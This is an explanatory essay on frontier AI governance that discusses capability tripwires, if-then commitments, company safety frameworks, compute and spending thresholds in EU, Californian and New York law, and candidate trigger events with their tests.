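# Designing a Capability Tripwire for Frontier AI

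## What a capability tripwire is

A capability tripwire is a test result, fixed in advance, that obliges an AI developer or a government to pause or restrict development. It applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers usually learn what such a model can do by testing it during and after training, and they might find abilities that could cause great damage, such as advising on a biological weapon, breaking into defended computer networks, or carrying out AI research without human help. With a tripwire, the developer or regulator decides how to respond before anyone finds such an ability.

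A tripwire rests on a promise that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment in the first of two papers he wrote in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His worked example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction.

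### Origins

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies built on such commitments in 2023. Karnofsky worked with METR on it, so he writes as an advocate in his papers, though he is candid about the weaknesses. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The following month, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several leading companies released safety policies at the British government's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices that included thresholds tied to safeguards and preparations to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by mid-2024.

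In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Karnofsky published his first paper that September and his second, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), in December. The second paper proposed six candidate tripwires and paired them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In it, Karnofsky observed that companies had so far published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

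A developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards is now usually called a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with one in December 2025. Six Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such policy when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of these documents. The label is used loosely, since only nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds and only eight contained conditions for halting development. Some therefore have no tripwire in the full sense.

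Legislators have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits. Commitments fixed in advance can also change. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, according to the index of METR's *Published company policies*, and some revisions to company policies have weakened earlier pledges.

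### The five parts

A complete tripwire consists of an indicator, a threshold, a measurement procedure, a decision rule and a response. Karnofsky's example contains material for each part, though he does not divide tripwires in quite this way.

The indicator is the quantity that testers measure. Karnofsky worries about a model whose interactive advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The most direct indicator would be the model's uplift, which is the difference between the share of such people who succeed with the model's help and the share who succeed using only search engines and textbooks.

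The threshold is the indicator value that matters. Karnofsky suggests, as an illustration, that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He does not derive this figure or specify how much damage would count as catastrophic.

Measurement is harder, because the ideal experiment would require participants to make and release a real weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Participants could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans but is about as difficult to handle. This is expensive and slow. Testers could also have a human expert act as a future AI model and advise one group of participants over chat while a control group works alone. This trial doesn't measure any particular model, but it shows where novices get stuck and how much expert advice helps them. Testers can also turn the transcripts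 into automated questions, such as one that presents a participant's photograph of a failed step and asks for a diagnosis. The cheapest option is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

The procedure also has to specify elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model that looks incapable may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. A model may also look more capable than it is because it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

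A decision rule specifies what follows from a test result. Cheap tests are informative mainly when the model scores low. If a model answers biology questions worse than a person working without AI, it would probably make a poor substitute for an expert adviser, and development can continue. A high score on the same questions proves much less, since answering questions is far easier than coaching a beginner through months of laboratory work. The rule therefore has to state in advance whether a high score leads to a harder test or an immediate response. According to Karnofsky, once a model does well on the hardest feasible test, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer should arguably act as if there were a strong possibility that the model has it.

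The response is what the developer must then do. In the novice example, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy of these numerical parameters can run the model and strip out its refusals. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, and Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing development once warning signs appear.

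Early company policies differed most visibly on this last part, without which a threshold commits a company to little more than discussing what to do. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in 2024, barred deployment of a model that still rated "high" after mitigation and barred further development of one that rated "critical". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but left the company to choose among them case by case.

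### Danger level, alarm level and safety margin

Safeguards take time to build. Getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably was an unsolved problem when Karnofsky wrote, and protecting model weights against a capable thief requires long preparation. If developers start this work only once a model is dangerous, the model will lack adequate safeguards until the work is finished.

For this reason a tripwire needs two values of the indicator. The danger level is the value at which severe harm becomes plausible without new safeguards. The alarm level is the lower value at which the response must start if it is to finish before the model, or its successor, reaches the danger level. The distance between them is the safety margin. In the novice example, the danger level might be Karnofsky's one-in-ten chance of success. The alarm might go off at a smaller chance, or when novices with the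 model's help can complete some of the hardest laboratory steps but not the whole task.

Karnofsky calls this a "buffer", and the UK Government had already recommended deliberately low buffer thresholds in 2023 to keep developers from overshooting the thresholds that matter most. The margin also gives some protection against poor elicitation, since a model may be more capable than its test score indicates. However, a wider margin will lead developers to restrict some models that pose no serious danger. The right width depends on how fast models improve and how often anyone tests them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these buffers among the points on which developers' frameworks differ.

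### Risk thresholds, red lines and proxies

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, and other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation guidance under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

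For the novice example, a risk threshold would cap the increase in the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Testing the model isn't enough to estimate that increase, because it also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can buy the materials, and how well the authorities watch for them. If suppliers of synthetic DNA controlled access strictly enough, the same model might add very little risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A company that had to stay under a risk limit would also have an incentive to produce low estimates.

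Later work has criticized this compromise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds stand in for risk and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a capability test shows whether a model has an ability, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Both criticisms are fair, and they are reasons to revisit a threshold's level as the world changes. But they do not make risk estimates any more reliable, and a tripwire has to rest on something testers can observe.

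A red line is an absolute ban, modeled on arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines prohibit a whole category of weapon rather than try to manage its risks. A tripwire allows development to resume once the safeguards work, whereas a true red line does not. In practice, a proposed red line can include a condition, which makes it harder to distinguish from a tripwire. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, which would forbid AI systems to improve themselves or one another unless humans explicitly approved the work and helped with it. The criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

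A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the capability of concern. The best-known one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues regard compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely.

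### What makes a tripwire narrow

A narrow tripwire covers one capability, defined precisely enough that two independent testers would agree on whether a model has it. The UK Government proposed nearly the same standard in 2023, asking for testable observations on which several observers with the same information would agree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard for evaluators with access to the same resources.

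Company thresholds for the novice-weapon case mostly fall short of this standard. The table lists the key terms of five, as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| Developer | Who receives help | How much help counts | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | None |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
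| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | "Enabling" the development of a weapon | None |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a STEM education | "Meaningful uplift" | None |

Suppose 3 percent of novices complete a stand-in task with a search engine and 8 percent complete it with the model. Under most of these wordings, one tester could call that difference meaningful and another could call it minor. Under Karnofsky's threshold of 10 percent, they would have to agree that the model had not reached it, provided the trial was large enough to tell 8 percent from 10.

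What a model is compared with matters as much as the number set as the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI models, because each release can then look like a small step while the total danger keeps growing. It also notes that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross the first and not the second. Companies also often rely on internal tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed either threshold.

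### The case for a narrow trigger, and the case against

The main argument for narrowness is political. People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and how soon the danger might arrive, but they do not need to settle this to accept a narrow if-then commitment. Someone who expects models to coach novice weapon-makers next year will expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen can expect it to require little beyond the tests. Developers carry on as before unless a model trips the wire, so the commitment is much easier to accept than an unconditional pause.

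A tripwire also has practical benefits, because test designers know what they are trying to detect and companies can plan. Anthropic, for example, reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next tier of safeguards. But the compromise is probably more fragile than it looks. A sceptic who agreed to a threshold because it seemed remote has a strong reason to dispute the test once a model comes close. And Karnofsky concedes that people who consider the risks huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such scheme cautious enough.

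The objection to a narrow tripwire is that it misses dangers outside the named capability. A model that is useless to beginners might still help trained scientists in a state weapons programme, and a trial with novices would not detect this. Jackson and colleagues argue that testing capabilities in isolation leaves blind spots, because real harm depends on how several abilities combine with the behaviour of attackers and the defences of their targets. Changes to developers' frameworks give this objection some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and autonomous replication.

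Karnofsky accepts much of this in his first Carnegie Endowment paper. He grants that the most important risks may be ones nobody is studying yet, and that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that accumulate through many small incidents. His partial answer is that different threats often call for the same safeguards. Strong security for model weights, adopted because of biological weapons, would also protect against the theft of a model that is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. This overlap helps only if some tripwire has already required the developer to build that security.

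It is better to set several narrow tripwires, and to keep looking for trouble outside them, than to widen the trigger to cover any "dangerous" model. A developer that wanted to continue could always dispute that its model was dangerous. In 2023 the UK Government recommended something similar. It warned that predefined tests were unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably, and suggested that risk assessments also draw on expert forecasts, information from other developers and unexpected findings from exploratory testing. Such evidence requires judgment, and two testers may well weigh it differently.

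## Why model size and training spending are weak triggers

Testing what a model can do is slow, and the results can be disputed, so legislators have mostly based their rules on what goes into a model. The obvious measures are its size, the amount of computation used to train it, and the cost of that computation.

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Larger models tend to be more capable, and anyone who holds a model can count its parameters. But Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the count can change without much effect on what the model can do. Mixture-of-experts models have many more parameters without necessarily being more capable. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily weakening it, and a legal limit on size would encourage them to do this.

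One Nvidia A100, a chip for training AI models, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A developer would need about 5,300 of them running for ten weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and ten times as many to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

Training cost depends on compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume that the developer rents newer chips at an optimistic $1.80 an hour, and they exclude staff and experiments. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $7 million by about 2031, and a fixed cost threshold would stop covering the model even though the model had not changed.

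### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a compute trigger is that it can apply before training begins, when there is no model to test. A developer has to plan a large run in detail to reserve the chips, so it can report the expected number of operations in advance. Cloud companies can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, whereas checking a claim about capabilities may require access to the model itself.

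Compute also tracked capability fairly well for several years. Researchers found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and a model's prediction error. A developer could not easily escape a rule by cutting compute without ending up with a worse model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, adds that a threshold set at the most expensive models automatically spares small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that because scaling required scarce chips and energy, regulators could see who was attempting it and roughly predict the result.

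Compute has always been only loosely linked to danger. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but the link they describe depends on three imperfect correlations: compute with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk.

### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Company test | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model |
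| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published safety framework and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the additional duties | Transparency reports from all frontier developers, with further duties for large ones |

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU threshold, but can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

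California's threshold applies to the developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most duties apply only to frontier developers that also meet the revenue test, which includes their affiliates' revenue. New York originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million overall. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act adopted California's revenue test instead.

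Neither of two earlier attempts is in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, and to report their security measures and the results of adversarial tests. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it would also have covered versions of such a model fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

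Crossing any of these thresholds leads to paperwork, testing or security work. It does not by itself require a developer to pause, so none of them is a tripwire in the full sense.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *r* years. That is about 2.1 years at a factor of 3 a year, 1.3 years at 6, and 10 months at 16. After a tenfold fall, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^25, so a developer could reach it far below California's threshold.

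Legislation is slow by comparison. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, a little over a year before it takes effect. In that time, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about threefold at the slowest of these rates and nearly eighteenfold at the fastest. A cost threshold becomes outdated even sooner, because chips also get cheaper. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year and chip prices fall at the pace Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of a fixed capability drops tenfold in about 19 months.

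Nobody knows the true rate with much confidence. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on it and no agreement on how to measure the "same" performance. Prediction error changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to real-world use. Scores on practical tasks are more relevant, but they can jump suddenly, and they depend on the prompts and on any training added after the main run. Estimates can differ enormously even for a single advance. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that the "reasoning" techniques of 2024 cut the pretraining needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened them to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

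Regularly updating the threshold would help, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. Lowering it keeps it near a fixed level of capability, but also covers start-ups and academics who can now afford such models. Raising it exempts them, but also exempts more capable models. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, whereas California's Department of Technology advises the Legislature on refining the law's scope.

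### Distillation and reuse

Even without better algorithms, a developer can reduce training compute by using an existing model. In distillation, it trains a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model the developer has already trained, and using more compute when the model runs. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

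Lawmakers can write distillation into the definition. New York's Act as first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's has no explicit clause for them, according to a comparison on JD Supra. But such a clause leaves room for dispute over which operations to count. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 operations generating synthetic data with a large model and 6 × 10^24 training a small model on it. A recital of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts the small model above the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, which leaves it well below.

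*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists more questions of this kind. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, every operation it performs might count as training. If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, a developer might use that design to build a successor that falls below the threshold. A regulator could answer each question, but the answers would differ between states and would need revising as methods change. Compute is still easier to audit than capability, but developers can dispute the number more than its simplicity suggests.

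### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Most training compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Post-training then shaped the model's behaviour with little additional compute. In 2024 developers began to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training, giving a model problems to solve and strengthening whatever led to good answers. These methods produced large gains.

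The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. In the article's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

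These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Even so, a threshold set anywhere between the two models would have caught the weaker one and missed the stronger. This was not the only such reversal. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much without clearly beating the best rival models.

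Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators set thresholds about ten times lower than they otherwise would, as a buffer against later improvements in post-training, which they expected to be incremental. Epoch AI estimates that one set of techniques used up the whole buffer.

This pattern may not last. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model mainly because it lacked the time and experimental compute to apply the new methods at full scale. It noted that post-training was growing fast enough to soon make up a large part of total compute, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A compute threshold would become more useful if capability rose with compute again. But it will still fail whenever researchers find another way to improve models with little extra compute, and regulators will probably learn of that only afterwards.

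### Inference and tools

Even a correct count of training compute leaves out inference, the computation a model performs to answer a request. The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) do better on many tasks when they have longer to work, so the same model's abilities depend on how much inference compute it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Five months after o1 appeared, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) stated that no known model had yet crossed 10^26 operations.

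*Beyond Training* reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches an obligation to inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) offers a partial answer: if dangerous performance requires very large amounts of inference, only operators of big computing clusters could achieve it, and governments could monitor those clusters. Such monitoring would help against someone running a model at great expense, but less against a small model that is already dangerous on an ordinary budget, or an operator who splits the work among many machines.

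A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. Developers now combine several models with search, code execution and programs that divide a long task into steps. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The same model can also score very differently under two test set-ups. None of this changes the number of operations in the original training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

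Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. This is sensible for most of them, since few firms that add a chatbot to a website need a plan for catastrophic risks. But the law also exempts a company that builds tools that make another developer's model able to hack systems autonomously.

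### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism mistakes the thresholds' purpose. They think a compute threshold should determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results should then determine which safeguards those developers need. A crude measure like compute can justify modest duties, but expensive or restrictive duties need better evidence.

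Other regulators also use simple measures to decide what to examine more closely. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create. User numbers are a reasonable way to decide which platforms need scrutiny, although they don't prove that a platform is harmful.

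This is a good defence of compute as a filter, and it also shows how to set the threshold. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests, and the regulator can then release it from further duties. A dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. The threshold should therefore be low, and a regulator needs some other way to reach models beneath it, as the European Commission has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling". A regulator can treat high compute as a reason to examine a model without taking low compute as proof that a model is safe.

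Some advocates of a pause would rely on compute much more heavily. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using it as the primary trigger for halting training runs worldwide. They argue that capability tests cannot detect dangers nobody thought to test for, but a compute limit can stop a run before such dangers appear. A panel of experts would lower the limit to keep up with algorithmic progress whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

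A compute limit can act earlier than any test. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also judge that there are no technical obstacles to defining compute thresholds, while measurable capability thresholds still need significant work. But the proposed correction would come too late, because the panel would learn that a smaller run can produce a dangerous model only after someone had completed such a run within the limit. If compute were the sole trigger for a pause, it would also stop large harmless runs, which would make political support harder to maintain. Compute works better as a backstop, because nobody should attempt a run far larger than any before it without prior review.

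### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers instead of individual models. Ball had argued in an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the corporate entity would go out of date more slowly as a basis for regulation than any definition of a frontier model. Their joint proposal includes sample wording for a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

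A rule based on a company's research spending might work better than one based on counting the operations in a training run, as GPT-5 shows. Its final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A spending rule would have covered OpenAI in both years, whichever model it released. It would also cover risks that aren't tied to one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

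The revenue tests in California and New York move partway towards this idea, but revenue is a poor substitute for research spending. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing. California would class it as a frontier developer but exempt it from most of the state's duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover it from the start.

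Their proposal also fixes a weakness in capability tripwires. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A spending threshold would prevent this, because covered companies would have to run capability tests whatever they expected to find. But the threshold can't replace those tests, because a company that spends $1 billion a year is always above it, and spending doesn't show when a model has become dangerous enough to require a pause.

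Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle this with existing banking rules on common control, especially since so few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous capabilities that spread beyond those firms. Epoch AI's review of 2025 suggests that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, on open models that can run on a personal computer. A rule for billion-dollar companies would give the authorities some early warning, but it would not cover a small developer who built the same thing a year later.

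## Which observable events could serve as a trigger

Compute and spending work only as filters, so a tripwire needs a more direct observable trigger, such as a test score, a successful attack on a practice network, or a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

A good trigger should meet six conditions. The event should have a credible route to severe harm. It should come early enough for people to act, and developers and governments should be able to afford the test for it. Developers should not be able to manipulate the result. Outsiders should be able to check the result, and harmless systems should rarely set off the trigger. These conditions conflict, since the tests closest to real harm tend to be the slowest and most expensive.

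### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

In his second paper, Karnofsky focuses on the route to harm and how to test for it. He sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, so he says little about gaming or outside checks.

He looks for capabilities that meet five criteria. Widely deploying a model with the capability, without new safeguards, must plausibly add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards must be hard to build, because a developer should adopt easy ones as soon as the risk seems possible. The potential damage must be very large, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description must be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, so he mostly keeps to things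 that some human experts can already do and that a remote worker could do from a computer.

The damage criterion rules out many candidates because it takes into account how society would adapt. A model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, since banks would probably respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection.

Six capabilities remain on his list.

| Tripwire capability | Most direct test |
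|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt comparable but harmless laboratory work with the model's help |
| Raising several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally require leading experts |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber staff of that standard use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
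| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Vulnerability researchers work with the model, and testers see whether they find many more |
| Greatly lowering the cost of professional persuasion | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial compares its cost per changed vote with that of traditional methods |
| Doing all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress by any other means | Models attempt realistic research tasks, and developers watch for faster overall progress |

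Karnofsky offers the list as a sketch. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates, but no one had published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the two cyber capabilities than for some of the others. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, and annual losses from major attacks seemed to be falling. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

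Persuasion is the least convincing tripwire on the list because a tripwire should settle the developer's response in advance, and it is unclear what the response to this one should be. Karnofsky suggests that it might be strict limits, or it might be letting everyone use the model for persuasion so that rule-breakers gain no special advantage.

AI research belongs on the list for a different reason, which is that a model that could do it might soon help with weapons, hacking and persuasion as well. Karnofsky also expects AI research to be among the first kinds of research that models automate, because developers are working hard on it and experiments give fast feedback. Its automation could therefore give early warning of similar abilities in fields such as robotics.

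### Limit evaluations and cheaper stand-ins

The table outlines Karnofsky's limit evaluations, which he thinks developers could in principle run and use within about a year. Developers cannot repeat a months-long laboratory trial for every new version of a model, so they need quicker tests to use between trials.

A quick test can replace a limit evaluation if a model must be able to pass the quick test to pass the harder one. For example, a model that cannot fix a bug in a short training script is unlikely to complete a whole research project, so failing the quick test is strong evidence that the model would fail the harder one.

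Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would pass the limit evaluation. Of the models that would pass it, 98 percent also pass the cheap test, as do 60 percent of those that would fail it. If the new model fails the cheap test, the chance that it would pass the limit evaluation drops to about 1 percent. If it passes the cheap test, the chance rises only to 29 percent.

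The reassurance depends on the 98 percent figure. If it were 80 percent, a model that failed the cheap test would still have an 11 percent chance of being able to pass the hard one. A model could fail the first but be able to pass the second because testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or because it could reach the same result by a route that no human expert would take. Karnofsky raises a version of the second problem, noting that models might speed up AI research with skills unlike those of human researchers.

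Simple tests also become less informative as models improve. Once 95 percent of less capable models can also pass, a pass barely raises the testers' 20 percent estimate that a model has the capability. They then need a harder test, which they may not have. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) criticises company frameworks for generally not specifying the tests that would detect their thresholds, and recommends considerable investment in limit evaluations.

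Under one company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company begins testing a model for dangerous capabilities when it exceeds certain benchmark scores. If those tests are not ready by then, the company promises to halt development until they are. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, because a high score leads to a better test and need not be treated as proof of danger. The framework is vaguer about what happens after testing. The assessors gave the company 25 percent for its policy on halting development, and noted that it had set no explicit threshold for a pause once it found a dangerous capability.

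### Comparing eight possible triggers

The table rates eight kinds of event against the six conditions. The ratings are rough judgments that assume competent testers with good access to the model.

| Event | Route to severe harm | Early enough | Cost of testing | Hard to game | Outsiders can check | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Weak | Yes | Low | No | Yes | No |
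| Time horizon | Moderate | Yes | Moderate, and rising | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| End-to-end research project | Strong | Partly | High | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Share of research work done by AI | Moderate | Yes | Low | No | Only with company records | No |
| Acceleration factor | Strong | Often late | Moderate | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Measured uplift to novices | Strong | Yes, if the trial ends before release | High | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
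| Completed simulated attack | Fairly strong | Yes | Moderate to high | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Real-world incident | Direct | No | None | Hard to stage, easy to hide | Partly | Mostly |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a developer can train a model on similar problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has automated, or whether human oversight is keeping up.

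A time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, comes closer to real work. It has no maximum score, and testers can project its trend to estimate when a model will reach a threshold. But Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the trend is getting harder to measure reliably, because tasks that take people several days are hard to assemble.

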